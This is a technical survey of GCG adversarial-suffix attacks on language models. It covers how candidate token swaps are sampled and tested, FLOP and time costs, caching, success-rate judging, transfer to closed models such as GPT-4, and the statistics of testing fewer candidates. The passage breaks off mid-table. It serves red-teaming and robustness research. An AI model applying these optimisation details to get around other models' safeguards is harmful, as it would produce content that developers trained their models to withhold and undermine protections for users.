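# The Cost of Testing Candidate Tokens in Adversarial Attacks on Language Models, and What Is Lost by Testing Fewer

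## Why these attacks test hundreds of token changes at every step

An adversarial attack on a language model is an input that makes the model produce output its developers trained it to withhold. Until 2023, people wrote most of these inputs by hand, through trial and error. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that searches for them automatically. GCG adds a short run of arbitrary text to a user's request and changes that text piece by piece to make the model comply.

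At each step, GCG runs the full model on 512 slightly different versions of the added text and keeps one. A standard attack has 500 steps, and *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts the total at 256,000 model evaluations, which take nearly all of the attack's compute. Many later methods therefore test fewer versions, or screen them with something that needs less compute than the full model. How much this weakens the attack depends on why GCG tests so many versions.

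### Tokens, suffix and loss

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can handle, which has 32,000 entries for the Llama-2 models. The model's first layer replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of several thousand numbers, and the later layers compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Looking up an embedding is equivalent to multiplying the matrix of all embeddings by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the token's position and a 0 everywhere else. This form matters here because GCG takes its gradient with respect to the one-hot vector.

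GCG leaves the user's request alone and appends an adversarial suffix, the run of tokens that the attack is free to change. It also needs a target string, the output that the attack tries to make the target model (the model under attack) produce. The loss measures how unlikely that output still is:

L(s) = −log p(y | x, s) = −[ log p(y₁ | x, s) + log p(y₂ | x, s, y₁) + … + log p(y_H | x, s, y₁ … y_H₋₁) ]

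Here x is the fixed text, s is the suffix and y₁ to y_H are the tokens of the target string. The loss is 0 if the model is certain to produce the target string, 0.69 if the probability is one half, and 4.6 if it is one in a hundred. The attack looks for the suffix with the lowest loss. One forward pass over the fixed text, the suffix and the target string gives all H probabilities, so the model doesn't need to generate any text.

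The target string is usually just the opening of an answer, such as "Sure, here is" followed by the wording of the request. Zou and colleagues didn't use a complete answer because a request has many acceptable answers, and a full text would single out one of them. It would also tie the suffix to one request, when they wanted suffixes that work on many. Targeting only the first word is too loose, because a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and do something harmless would also make "Sure" more likely. The loss is therefore a proxy for getting a full answer, based on the assumption that a model that has begun by agreeing will probably carry on.

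### Why gradient descent alone does not work

An attacker targeting an image classifier can change each pixel value slightly in the direction the gradient indicates. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't change them by small amounts. An attacker can instead run gradient descent on the token embeddings, and Zou and colleagues found such attacks relatively trivial to construct. But the resulting vectors typically match no token, so an attacker can't enter them into a public chat interface, which accepts only text.

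Two earlier methods tried to cross that gap. PEZ optimises embeddings while repeatedly snapping them to real tokens, and GBDA optimises a probability distribution over tokens. Zou and colleagues tested both on 100 strings that the model had to reproduce exactly, giving each method 16 parallel attempts per string and keeping the best. Neither method got the open models Vicuna-7B or Llama-2-7B-Chat to produce any of the strings. Their average loss was at least 2.3, while GCG's was 0.1 on Vicuna and 0.3 on Llama-2.

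An attack could instead ignore gradients and test every possible single-token change. For a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, that means 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 changes. Testing them all and keeping the best typically performs well, according to Zou and colleagues, but it is impractical in most settings because the attack must repeat the whole search at every step. GCG approximates this exhaustive search with less computation.

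### One step of GCG

With the settings that Zou and colleagues used in their comparisons, one step goes as follows.

1. The target model runs once forward and once backward on the request, the current suffix and the target string. The backward pass gives a gradient for every possible token at every suffix position, 640,000 numbers in all. Each number is the inner product of two vectors: the gradient at that position's embedding, and the embedding of the token that might go there. This is why a single pass suffices to score the whole vocabulary.
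2. At each position, the k = 256 tokens with the most negative gradient form the shortlist. Over 20 positions that makes 5,120 changes, or 0.8% of the total.
3. The algorithm draws B = 512 candidates. For each one it picks a position at random, then a token at random from that position's shortlist. Every shortlisted change has the same chance, whatever its rank. The draws are independent in the published pseudo-code, so some candidates come up twice, and by simple probability a batch of 512 holds about 487 different ones.
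4. The target model computes the true loss of each candidate, which takes 512 forward passes.
5. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix.

The last step of the pseudo-code picks the best candidate in the batch without comparing it with the suffix it replaces. If all 512 candidates are worse than the current suffix, the least bad one still replaces it and the loss goes up. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, a set of lecture slides by Wang, Zou and colleagues, describes this step as making the substitution that decreases the loss most, which could wrongly suggest that the loss falls every time. For their attacks on other companies' models, Zou and colleagues used the suffix with the lowest loss from each run.

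*Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) points out that the search continues only from the selected suffix, so a close second usually gets no further compute, even if it would have led to a better result.

GCG tests many random draws from the shortlist because the gradient only approximates the effect of changing a token. The gradient describes what happens when a position receives, in the slides' phrase, "a little bit of" another token, but a real change swaps the token entirely. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) therefore concludes that one has to check each new suffix to learn whether it lowers the loss at all. The gradient narrows 640,000 changes to 5,120, and after that GCG relies on exact testing. Wang and colleagues likewise advise anyone building such an attack not to trust the approximation too much and to run the full model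 on many replacements at all positions.

The GCG algorithm has not changed, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) still describes the same loop. But its settings vary, which affects every comparison with "standard GCG". Gray Swan AI's *nanoGCG*, a widely used implementation, keeps the 512 candidates, the shortlist of 256 and the 20-token start, but stops after 250 steps. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024) allows up to 1,000 steps. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 200 steps with only 100 candidates each, to keep the computation feasible. The total number of candidate tests in a GCG run can therefore be anywhere from 20,000 to 512,000.

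### From HotFlip to GCG

Between 2017 and 2023, gradient-based attacks came to rely less on the gradient and more on exact testing. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) fooled a news classifier by changing single characters. It estimated the effect of every possible change with one forward and one backward pass, then made the change with the best estimate without first computing its exact loss. The paper presents this as the method's advantage, because one backward pass saves many forward passes. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), which searched for prompts that bring out what a model knows, added exact testing. For one prompt token at a time, it took the k replacements with the best gradients, ran the model on each and kept the one that did best. In the sentiment experiments, k was 10 or 100. GCG kept this scheme but tests candidates from all positions together,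 so exact testing now determines which position changes as well as which token goes there.

The change from AutoPrompt to GCG, which Zou and colleagues call seemingly minor, had a large measured effect. With the same nominal batch size of 512, GCG got Vicuna-7B to output 88% of the target strings exactly, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57% and 3%. The comparison may favor GCG somewhat, because AutoPrompt works on one position per step, and a shortlist of 256 tokens for one position allows only 256 different changes. If AutoPrompt ran with exactly the same settings, at least half of its 512 tests were repeats, and the gap reflects the number of distinct candidates as well as their spread over positions.

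### What counts as a strong attack

Later work judges these attacks by three measures, which do not always move together.

Final loss is the most direct measure, because the search minimises it and no one has to interpret the model's answer. Small differences in loss can accompany large differences in success. When the goal was to make Llama-2 produce an exact string, AutoPrompt had an average loss of 0.9 and succeeded 3% of the time, while GCG had an average loss of 0.3 and succeeded 57% of the time. Loss is less closely tied to success when any compliant answer counts, because the target string covers only the opening words. On single requests of that kind, AutoPrompt succeeded 45% of the time on Llama-2 and GCG 56%.

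Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts judged successful. Success is easy to judge when the target is an exact string. For open-ended requests, the simplest method is refusal-string matching, which counts an answer as a success if it contains no stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". A stricter method uses another language model to judge whether the answer is actually harmful. Tan and colleagues applied both methods to the same GCG attacks. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, the ASR was 93.3% with refusal matching and 62.6% with GPT-4o as the judge. On Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 68.7% and 39.9%. The choice of method therefore changed the ASR by about 30 points on both models. On GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning, refusal matching didn't work because the stock phrases rarely appeared, and the ASR with the judge was 4.0%. In the index-gradient study, Li and colleagues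 checked for refusal words, then used ChatGPT-3.5 as a judge, then read the answers themselves. ASRs from papers that judge success differently are not comparable, and a faster attack that keeps its ASR under refusal matching may still have a lower ASR under a model judge.

Transfer is the success rate of a finished suffix on models not used in the search. It matters because GCG needs the target model's weights, which companies do not release for closed models. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on two Vicuna models and tried them on 388 requests, succeeding on 34.3% with GPT-3.5 and 34.5% with GPT-4. When they counted a request as broken if any of several suffixes worked, including some optimised on more models, the rates rose to 86.6% and 46.9%. In 2024 the index-gradient study measured the transfer of GCG suffixes from Vicuna again and found 10% on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4. The two studies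 judged success differently, and the models had probably changed too, because Zou and colleagues had warned the companies before publication and expected their examples to stop working.

Transfer can also get worse within a single run while the loss keeps falling, so more testing does not improve every measure. In one attack that Zou and colleagues tracked, transfer improved through the first half of the search, then declined as the loss continued to fall slowly. They interpreted this as a sign of overfitting to the models under attack.

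### Why defenders need strong attacks

Even if every attack tried so far has failed, a model may not be robust, because those attacks may have been weak. In experiments by Zou and colleagues, PEZ and GBDA both scored 0% on single harmful requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat, while GCG succeeded on 56% of the same requests. The model would have looked safe to a developer who tested it in 2023 with only PEZ and GBDA.

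The speed of an attack matters even more in adversarial training, where developers attack a model as they train it and teach it the right response, because every training example requires an attack. To keep training fast, Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their news classifier against a simplified attack that applied all of its character changes at once, after a single backward pass. The full attack, which searches for changes that work well together, succeeded 98.16% of the time before this training and 69.32% afterwards. They attributed the remaining failures mainly to the difference between the simplified attack used in training and the stronger one used in testing. This explanation is plausible, but they did not check it by training a second classifier against the full attack.

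## What one step costs, by calculation and by measurement

### Counting the operations

Nearly all of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying vectors by matrices whose entries are the model's parameters. For each token, the model multiplies every parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum. These are two operations per parameter, so a forward pass through a model with N parameters takes about 2N floating-point operations (FLOPs) per token. Some software counts the multiply and the add as one operation, which halves every figure. Research on language models usually counts them as two, and *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026), which measures the computation a medical assistant uses, states this convention explicitly.

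A backward pass takes about 4N floating-point operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, because each layer needs one matrix multiplication to pass the gradient back to its input and another to find the gradient for its own parameters. *Claudini* (2026), which used AI agents to develop new attack algorithms and compared them with 33 published ones, uses this rule to calculate the compute for every attack. It excludes embeddings from N and counts all the tokens the model reads, plus those in the target string.

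The rule ignores attention, the part of the model in which each token draws on earlier ones. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) adds a term for it, so that a token with L tokens of context costs

f(L) = 2N + 4 × layers × heads × head size × L

Llama-2-7B has 32 layers and 32 attention heads of size 128. With 100 tokens of context, the extra term for attention adds 0.4% to the computation, and the context would have to reach about 26,000 tokens for the term to double it. The term is therefore negligible for attacks on short prompts.

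One GCG step runs the model forward and backward once, for 2N + 4N per token, and then forward once for each of the B candidates. With T tokens in the whole sequence, the step costs

T × N × (2B + 6)

At B = 512, one step takes 1,030 units of T × N, and candidate testing accounts for 1,024 of them, or 99.4%. The other 6 units are the fixed part of the step. An efficient implementation needs only 4, because GCG doesn't change the model's parameters and can skip their gradients. This reduction barely matters at B = 512, but at B = 8 it raises the share of testing from 73% to 80%.

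*Claudini* offers a convenient example. In its main comparison, the model reads only a 15-token suffix and must produce a 10-token target, and each attack gets 10¹⁷ FLOPs. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one unit is 25 × 7 billion = 175 billion FLOPs, which gives these figures:

| Candidates per step (B) | Units per step | Share spent on testing | Steps within 10¹⁷ FLOPs | Candidates tested in all |
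|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1,030 | 99.4% | 555 | 284,000 |
| 256 | 518 | 98.8% | 1,103 | 282,000 |
| 64 | 134 | 95.5% | 4,264 | 273,000 |
| 8 | 22 | 72.7% | 25,974 | 208,000 |

Cutting the number of candidates from 512 to 64 reduces the computation per step by a factor of 7.7. Cutting it from 64 to 8 reduces the computation by a factor of 6.1, and cutting it from 8 to 1 by a factor of only 2.75. Each eightfold cut helps less than the last because the attack still has to compute the gradient, however few candidates it tests.

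The last column matters more for the quality of the attack. At a fixed budget, an attacker who cuts B from 512 to 64 tests almost as many candidates in total, but over nearly eight times as many steps. Each step chooses from a smaller sample, but there are many more chances to replace the current suffix.

### Measured time and FLOPs

*Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* reports both the time and the FLOPs for full GCG steps. On single harmful requests, with Llama-2-7B-Chat as the target model and one A100 (an NVIDIA data-centre GPU), a step took 9.2 seconds and 202.3 trillion FLOPs. When the goal was an exact string, a step took 8.9 seconds and 198.4 trillion FLOPs. At 9.2 seconds per step, a 500-step attack on one request takes 77 minutes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports roughly two hours per request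 for the same default attack, on a cluster of A100s and slower A6000s.

The 202.3 trillion figure probably counts a multiply and an add as one operation, although the paper that reports it does not say so. If they count as two, the formula gives a sequence of about 29 tokens. The suffix takes up 20 of these, which leaves too few for the request, the chat formatting and a target string that repeats the request. If they count as one, the sequence has about 58 tokens, which is plausible. The count for Vicuna-7B, 106.8 trillion, supports the same reading, because with two operations it would imply a sequence of 15 tokens, shorter than the suffix alone. If so, a Llama-2 step takes about 400 trillion FLOPs by the 2N rule, which counts a multiply and an add as two.

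Some doubt remains, because the convention does not explain why Vicuna needed only about half as many FLOPs as Llama-2 when the two models are the same size and faced the same requests. Some runs may have ended early while the averages still divided by all 500 steps. GCG succeeded on 99% of the requests with Vicuna and 69% with Llama-2, so early endings would have lowered Vicuna's average more. If so, a full step takes more FLOPs than the published average on both models. It seems safest to treat 202 trillion FLOPs per step as correct to within about a factor of two, which puts a standard 500-step attack at 1 to 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs.

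The relation between B and running time has stronger evidence. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Suffix-Based Jailbreak Evaluation with Prefix-Shared KV Cache*, ran GCG against Llama-3-8B with three values of B. The runs took 40 minutes at B = 16, 73 at B = 32 and 141 at B = 64. The formula predicts that a run with 64 candidates takes 3.53 times as long as one with 16, which matches the measured ratio. For 32 against 16, it predicts 1.84, and the measured ratio was 1.83. This suggests that the formula predicts real running times well even where B is small, but it doesn't show that the fixed part is all gradient computation, since any other fixed overhead per step would look the same. The ASR also fell, from 62% at B = 64 to 50% at B = 16, although these runs covered only 50 requests.

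### Savings that leave the candidates unchanged

Much of this cost comes from repeated work, and an attacker can remove some of it without testing fewer candidates.

The largest documented saving comes from reusing computation for the text before the suffix. This text, made up of the request and chat formatting, is the same for all 512 candidates. In these models, the results computed for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Every attention layer produces two vectors for each token, a key and a value, which later tokens use. A program can therefore compute the keys and values for the shared text once, store them in a KV cache, and run the model only on what follows. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) added this to GCG, and Gray Swan AI's nanoGCG does it by default.

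The gain depends on the length of the shared text. In HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, the average request has 78.4 tokens and the average target string 93.3. With a 20-token suffix, caching skips 78 of 192 tokens, which should make testing about 1.7 times faster. Wang and colleagues measured a drop from 221 to 142 minutes for GCG on Llama-2-7B, which makes it 1.56 times faster. Across five models, their own version of the cache made GCG 1.56 to 2.04 times faster. The ASR on Llama-2-7B was 64.0% without the cache and 66.7% with it, and a paired comparison over 10 random seeds showed no significant difference.

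Caching can take a lot of memory. Llama-2-7B stores about half a megabyte of keys and values per token in 16-bit precision. A simple implementation copies the cache for every candidate, so 512 copies of an 80-token prefix fill about 21 GB. In Wang and colleagues' tests on two A100s, GCG on Llama-2-7B needed 35 GB without a cache and 100 GB with the simple cache. Their version keeps one copy and expands it temporarily, one layer at a time, which reduced peak memory to 30 GB at the same speed. Three of the other attacks they tested on Llama-2-7B ran out of memory with the simple cache.

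Caching also makes FLOP counts ambiguous. *Claudini* counts all input and output tokens. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026), which measures a different kind of search with language models, excludes cached tokens. With HarmBench's average lengths and a 7-billion-parameter model, 10¹⁷ FLOPs are enough for about 72 GCG steps if every token is counted, and about 122 if cached tokens are excluded. If papers don't say which method they use, their FLOP counts for the same attack can therefore differ by a factor of 1.7.

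A second measure in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* is to store the loss of every candidate tested, so that repeats don't have to be evaluated again. Around 5% of the candidates in a standard batch are repeats, so this saves around 5% of the evaluations within a step. It saves more if the search returns to suffixes it has already tried.

Batching determines how many candidates the GPU processes at once. It lets a smaller card run the attack without changing the FLOPs or the list of candidates. An attacker whose card cannot hold 512 sequences can run them in eight groups of 64 and still choose the best of all 512. nanoGCG calls the number of candidates per step the "search width" and the number processed at a time the "batch size". The gradient needs extra memory because the program normally keeps every layer's results for the backward pass. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal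 (almost) anything* used gradient checkpointing, which discards most of these results and recomputes them when needed. This caused no slowdown in practice because the gradient is such a small part of the step, and it let attacks on LLaMA-7B fit on workstation cards such as the RTX A4000.

Lower precision also saves memory. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up 28 GB with 32-bit numbers and 14 GB with 16-bit numbers, and the examples in nanoGCG's documentation load the model in 16 bits. GPUs usually process 16-bit numbers faster too, though the number of operations stays the same.

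Batching and precision can change the results. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for robustness tests, requires users to choose the number format explicitly because it can affect a model's robustness. It also reports that a common way of generating answers in batches often gives different text from generating them one at a time. On Llama-3.1-8B, the batched answers matched the individual ones in only 19% of cases over 256 tokens, and a corrected version reached 71%. These figures concern generated answers, where one early difference changes everything after it. Candidate testing only computes a loss, so rounding should matter less there, but it can still reverse the order of two candidates with nearly equal losses and change the course of the search.

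Early stopping ends an attack once it succeeds. nanoGCG's version, which is off by default, stops the run as soon as the model's most likely token at every position matches the target string. A run that succeeds at step 100 of 500 then uses a fifth of the compute, but a run that never succeeds saves nothing, so the average saving is largest on models that are easy to break. Stopping early may leave a suffix with a higher loss than a full run would have reached, because the target tokens can be the most likely ones without being very likely.

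Compilation, which merges many small GPU operations into fewer large ones, saved almost no time in the one published test. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* tested it on a faster variant of GCG that screens candidates with a small draft model, and the time per step fell from 2.60 to 2.54 seconds. According to the paper, this is probably because large batches and long inputs keep the GPU busy with arithmetic, so the overhead of starting each operation hardly matters.

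### Four measures of cost

For every attack, *AdversariaLLM* records the number of queries (defined as forward passes through a model), the elapsed time, and the FLOPs. Memory use is a fourth measure, and it often determines whether an attack can run at all. The most efficient attack by one measure may not be the most efficient by another.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) presented BEAST as a fast attack that uses no gradients and builds its text by beam search, extending several promising versions in parallel. In the tests by Wang and colleagues on Llama-2-7B without a cache, BEAST took 26 minutes and GCG took 221, even though GCG tested only 64 candidates per step. But BEAST needed 112 GB of memory, compared with 35 GB for GCG, and succeeded on 39% of the requests, compared with 64% for GCG. BEAST also did far worse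 in *Claudini*'s comparison at equal FLOPs, on a task that asks for random tokens, where it ended with an average loss of 13.6 and GCG with 4.4.

A time limit also allows more searching on a faster GPU. BEAST originally stopped after one minute. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, considered this rule not comparable with the stopping rules of other attacks and let BEAST run for more FLOPs instead. They report the total FLOPs needed to produce each attack, a measure that doesn't depend on the GPU.

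Software has a large effect on time and memory too. When Wang and colleagues ran BEAST on Llama-2-7B with their own cache, it took 14 minutes and 81 GB. With SGLang, a program for serving language models to many users, it took under 10 minutes and 13 GB. GCG can't simply run on SGLang, because SGLang doesn't compute gradients. A low memory figure may therefore be due more to the software than to the attack.

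Testing fewer candidates doesn't always reduce memory either. When Wang and colleagues cut B from 64 to 16, the running time fell by 72%, but peak memory stayed at 40.8 GB because computing the gradients and losses set the peak in those runs.

Query counts are useful when an attacker pays for each request to a commercial model, or when the provider limits the number of requests. They can mislead as a measure of compute, because every forward pass counts the same whatever the size of the model. Running 512 candidates through a draft model with 124 million parameters adds 512 queries, but it takes about as many FLOPs as 9 passes through Llama-2-7B. Query counts also understate the compute needed for gradients. An attack based on continuous relaxation computes one gradient per step, which counts as a single query but takes as much compute as three forward passes.

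FLOP counts avoid these problems, but only if they are complete. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures how robust a model stays as attackers use more compute, counts the target model's forward and backward passes, any second model that writes the attacks, and the judge that evaluates each answer. *AdversariaLLM* counts the compute for finding an attack prompt separately from the compute for sampling answers to it. This matters when comparing GCG with Best-of-N, an attack that makes many small random changes to a request and samples answers until one is harmful. GCG uses nearly all its compute on the search and Best-of-N uses nearly all of its compute on sampling, so counting only one of these makes one attack appear to need almost no compute.

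Work that a GPU can do in parallel also counts the same in FLOPs as work it has to do in sequence. In the example with 10¹⁷ FLOPs, an attack with B = 8 takes almost 26,000 steps, and each must wait for the one before. Eight short sequences may be too few to keep a large GPU busy, in which case this attack would take longer than one with B = 512 and the same FLOPs. The runs by Wang and colleagues showed no such slowdown down to B = 16. However, they attacked up to 16 requests at once, so the GPUs had as many as 256 candidates to process per step, and an attacker working on a single request would not have that advantage.

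## What theory says is lost when fewer candidates are tested

How much an attack loses by cutting the batch from 512 candidates to 64 depends on how well the gradient has already separated good token changes from bad ones, and on how much worse the best of 64 random draws is than the best of 512. Some algebra and probability give a rough estimate of both.

### How the gradient estimates the effect of a swap

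Suppose a position in the suffix holds token a, and the attack considers replacing it with token b. Write e_a and e_b for the two embeddings, and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. The first-order estimate of the change in loss is

ΔL ≈ g · (e_b − e_a)

The formula takes the slope of the loss at e_a and extends it in a straight line to e_b. Ebrahimi and colleagues used the same estimate for swapping characters. The term g · e_a is the same for every candidate token, so the ranking at one position depends only on g · e_b. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) use this in *TAO-Attack* to show that GCG's shortlist contains the tokens with the largest estimated reduction in loss.

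The current token's gradient value doesn't affect the ranking, but it determines whether a replacement is estimated to lower the loss. If the current token has the tenth most negative value at its position, only nine of the 256 shortlisted tokens have an estimated loss below the current one. GCG still draws from all 256 with equal probability. Such cases probably become more common as the search goes on, because the suffix fills up with tokens that already rank well.

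### Why the estimate errs

A swap is a large jump, and the loss is curved. Xu and colleagues assume a standard limit on the curvature, which with Δ = e_b − e_a reads

L(e_a + Δ) ≤ L(e_a) + g · Δ + (K/2) ‖Δ‖²

Here K limits how quickly the gradient can change. The estimated reduction in loss grows in proportion to the length of the jump, but the possible error grows with its square. A token with an estimated reduction of 0.5 and a curvature penalty of 0.2 gives a real reduction of 0.3. A token twice as far away in the same direction has an estimated reduction of 1.0 and a penalty of 0.8, so the real reduction is only 0.2. At three times the distance the figures are 1.5 and 1.8, so the token ranked first by the gradient raises the loss by 0.3.

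The example assumes the worst curvature that the limit allows, and Xu and colleagues do not measure K for a real model. Still, the estimate can be less accurate for distant tokens, so several methods favour nearby ones. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which looks for tokens that models handle abnormally, searches only near the current token for this reason. Other methods penalise distance or rank candidates by direction before step size.

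Positions also interact. If an attack changes positions i and j together, the second-order expansion contains a term that neither single-token estimate includes:

ΔL ≈ g_i · Δ_i + g_j · Δ_j + Δ_iᵀ H_ij Δ_j + (curvature at each position)

H_ij describes how a change at one position alters the gradient at the other. GCG changes one token per step, so H_ij doesn't affect its estimate for any single swap. But H_ij does make the gradients at all other positions out of date after a swap, which is why GCG computes a new gradient at each step. Because of H_ij, two swaps may also lower the loss together when each raises it alone. An attack that tests single swaps will miss such a pair unless it happens to accept the first swap even though it raises the loss. For 20 positions and 32,000 tokens, there are about 195 billion pairs of swaps, far too many to test.

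*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) offers some indirect evidence about whether tokens interact. It studied optimised prompts that look garbled but affect a model in much the same way as natural prompts. Replacing one token with an "unknown" marker generally changed the model's output distribution more in the optimised prompts than in the natural ones. Few of the odd-looking tokens are therefore filler, so it is risky to treat a suffix as a few important tokens surrounded by noise. The result doesn't prove that the tokens interact, because each could contribute separately.

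### How well the estimate ranks real losses

In Faster-GCG, Li and colleagues compared the gradient's ranking of tokens with the true one. They optimised a single-token suffix for 100 steps and, at every tenth step, computed the true loss of the 64 tokens with the best gradients. Over these 640 cases, the concordance correlation coefficient between the two rankings was 0.044, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Adding a penalty for distance raised it to 0.285. This coefficient equals an ordinary rank correlation when both lists rank the same tokens.

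They read 0.044 as almost no correlation, which is fair for the top 64. It is weaker evidence about how useful the gradient is for choosing those 64 from the whole vocabulary. Similarly, height is a poor guide to skill among professional basketball players, since nearly all of them are tall, but it still helps to explain who became one. If the estimates and the true losses were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.3 over 32,000 tokens, the correlation among the top 64 would be only about 0.09. With 640 cases, the sampling error is about 0.04, so it is hard to tell 0.09 from 0.044. A one-token suffix is also an unusual case, because the attack depends entirely on that token.

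Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, looked at a wider range of ranks. They used GCG's gradient estimate, but their objective was to find text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, rather than to attack it. For 50 features, they revisited saved search paths and drew 64 new candidates at a time from a shortlist of 1,024 tokens. Swaps that improved the objective were spread almost evenly over the ranks, but the largest improvements were concentrated near the top. When they drew tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary instead, more of the improvements came from the better-ranked part.

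Together these results suggest that the gradient is useful for making a shortlist. Within the shortlist, it is a poor guide to whether a swap will help, but it gives some indication of how much the swap might help. The gradient estimate also systematically misses some useful swaps. When Cardoso and colleagues drew candidates from the model's own next-token probabilities, some of the swaps that improved the attack had very poor gradient ranks, mostly those involving punctuation and formatting tokens. Testing more of a gradient-based shortlist would not find them.

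### The best of B random draws

Since the ranking within the shortlist is so weak, testing a batch is much like drawing candidates at random and keeping the best. To illustrate, if the candidates' losses were independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the lowest loss would on average be 1.42σ below the mean in a batch of 8, 2.34σ below in a batch of 64, and 3.04σ below in a batch of 512. Testing 64 candidates instead of 512 would therefore keep 77% of the average reduction in loss with one eighth of the tests, so the larger batch seems wasteful.

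That figure overstates how well small batches do, because it measures progress from the average candidate. The attack needs to improve on its current suffix, which is the result of all the earlier steps and is usually much better than a random one-token change to it. The table shows what happens as the current suffix gets further ahead of the average candidate. A step that finds no improvement counts as zero in the average gain.

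| Current suffix's lead over the average candidate | Chance of an improvement, B = 512 | Chance of an improvement, B = 64 | Average gain, B = 512 | Average gain, B = 64 | Share of gain kept with B = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 3.04σ | 2.34σ | 77% |
| 2σ | 100% | 77% | 1.04σ | 0.39σ | 37% |
| 3σ | 50% | 8% | 0.17σ | 0.02σ | 14% |
| 4σ | 1.6% | 0.2% | 0.004σ | 0.0005σ | 13% |

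Early in a search, most of the 512 tests add little. Late in the search, improvements are so rare that each test adds about the same small chance of finding one, so running an eighth as many tests yields about an eighth of the gain. The model therefore predicts that, over the same number of steps, an attack with small batches will keep up with one using large batches at first and fall behind later.

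### Whether the search may move to a worse suffix

With the same compute, a search that uses smaller batches can take more steps. Eight batches of 64 contain as many draws as one batch of 512, so at a lead of 3σ they have the same 50% chance of finding at least one improvement. They need eight gradients instead of one, which adds about 4% to the computation, but if the search doesn't move between batches, the gradient stays the same and the program can reuse it. If the third batch finds an improvement, the remaining five can start from there.

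All this holds only if the search rejects candidates that are worse than the current suffix, which standard GCG doesn't do. If a search always moves to the best of its B candidates, its expected progress per step is the average lead of that best candidate minus the current lead, so it tends to stall at a lead of about 2.34σ with 64 candidates and 3.04σ with 512. At a lead of 3σ, a step with 64 candidates has a 92% chance of raising the loss, and the lead shrinks by 0.66σ on average. With 512 candidates, it grows by 0.04σ on average.

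Several later versions of GCG do reject worse candidates. *The Safety Operator* (2026), which searches for tokens to append to a safety instruction, accepts the best candidate only if it improves on the loss. The pseudo-code in *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), which tries to recover the input behind a given output, also keeps a swap only if it lowers the loss. Each paper presents its procedure as GCG, so a reader can't tell from the name alone which rule an experiment used.

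A search that rejects candidates that don't help can get stuck. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) uses a two-token vocabulary and tests only the token with the best gradient at each position. If none of these candidates helps, the text stays the same, so the next step would produce the same candidates. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024), which constructs passages to mislead document retrieval, avoids this by testing the next tier of tokens after a step without improvement.

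Standard GCG draws its candidates at random from a shortlist of 5,120 swaps, so a second batch from the same suffix contains mostly new ones. Under the normal model, about seven swaps on the shortlist improve on a suffix with a lead of 3σ, and about one does at 3.5σ. At 4σ there is probably none, in which case further testing on that shortlist cannot help. *GreedyPixel* (2025), an attack on image classifiers that also accepts only improvements, describes its end points as coordinate-wise local minima, where no change to a single pixel lowers the loss, and reports that they were often close to the best possible result. There is less reason to expect this for text, where each change is a jump to a different token and a better suffix may require several changes at once.

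Occasional moves to a worse suffix may therefore help the search escape. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* tested GCG with simulated annealing, which accepts some worse moves but becomes stricter over time. On single requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat, it reports an ASR of 68% with annealing and 69% without, judged by refusal phrases. This is not a clean test of the acceptance rule, because the time per step also fell from 9.2 to 2.7 seconds, and changing the rule would hardly save any time by itself.

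### Screening with an imperfect proxy

An attack can also save computation by ranking all 512 candidates with something that takes less computation to run than the target model, such as a small draft model, and testing only the top-ranked ones on the target. How well this works depends on the correlation ρ between the ranking score and the true loss.

If the proxy score and the true loss are jointly normal with correlation ρ, a candidate whose proxy score is z standard deviations better than average has a true loss that averages ρ × z standard deviations better. The proxy's first choice out of 512 therefore gains 3.04ρσ on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the true loss. With ρ = 0.5 this is 1.52σ, about the same as testing ten random candidates on the target model. The rest of the proxy's apparent advantage is luck, because choosing the best of 512 noisy scores also selects for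 favorable noise.

The attack can recover most of the loss by testing several of the proxy's top choices. The next table gives the average distance between the best tested candidate and the mean of all 512. Testing all 512 would give 3.04σ.

| Correlation between proxy and true loss | Only the first choice | Top 16 tested | Top 64 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 0 | 1.77σ | 2.34σ |
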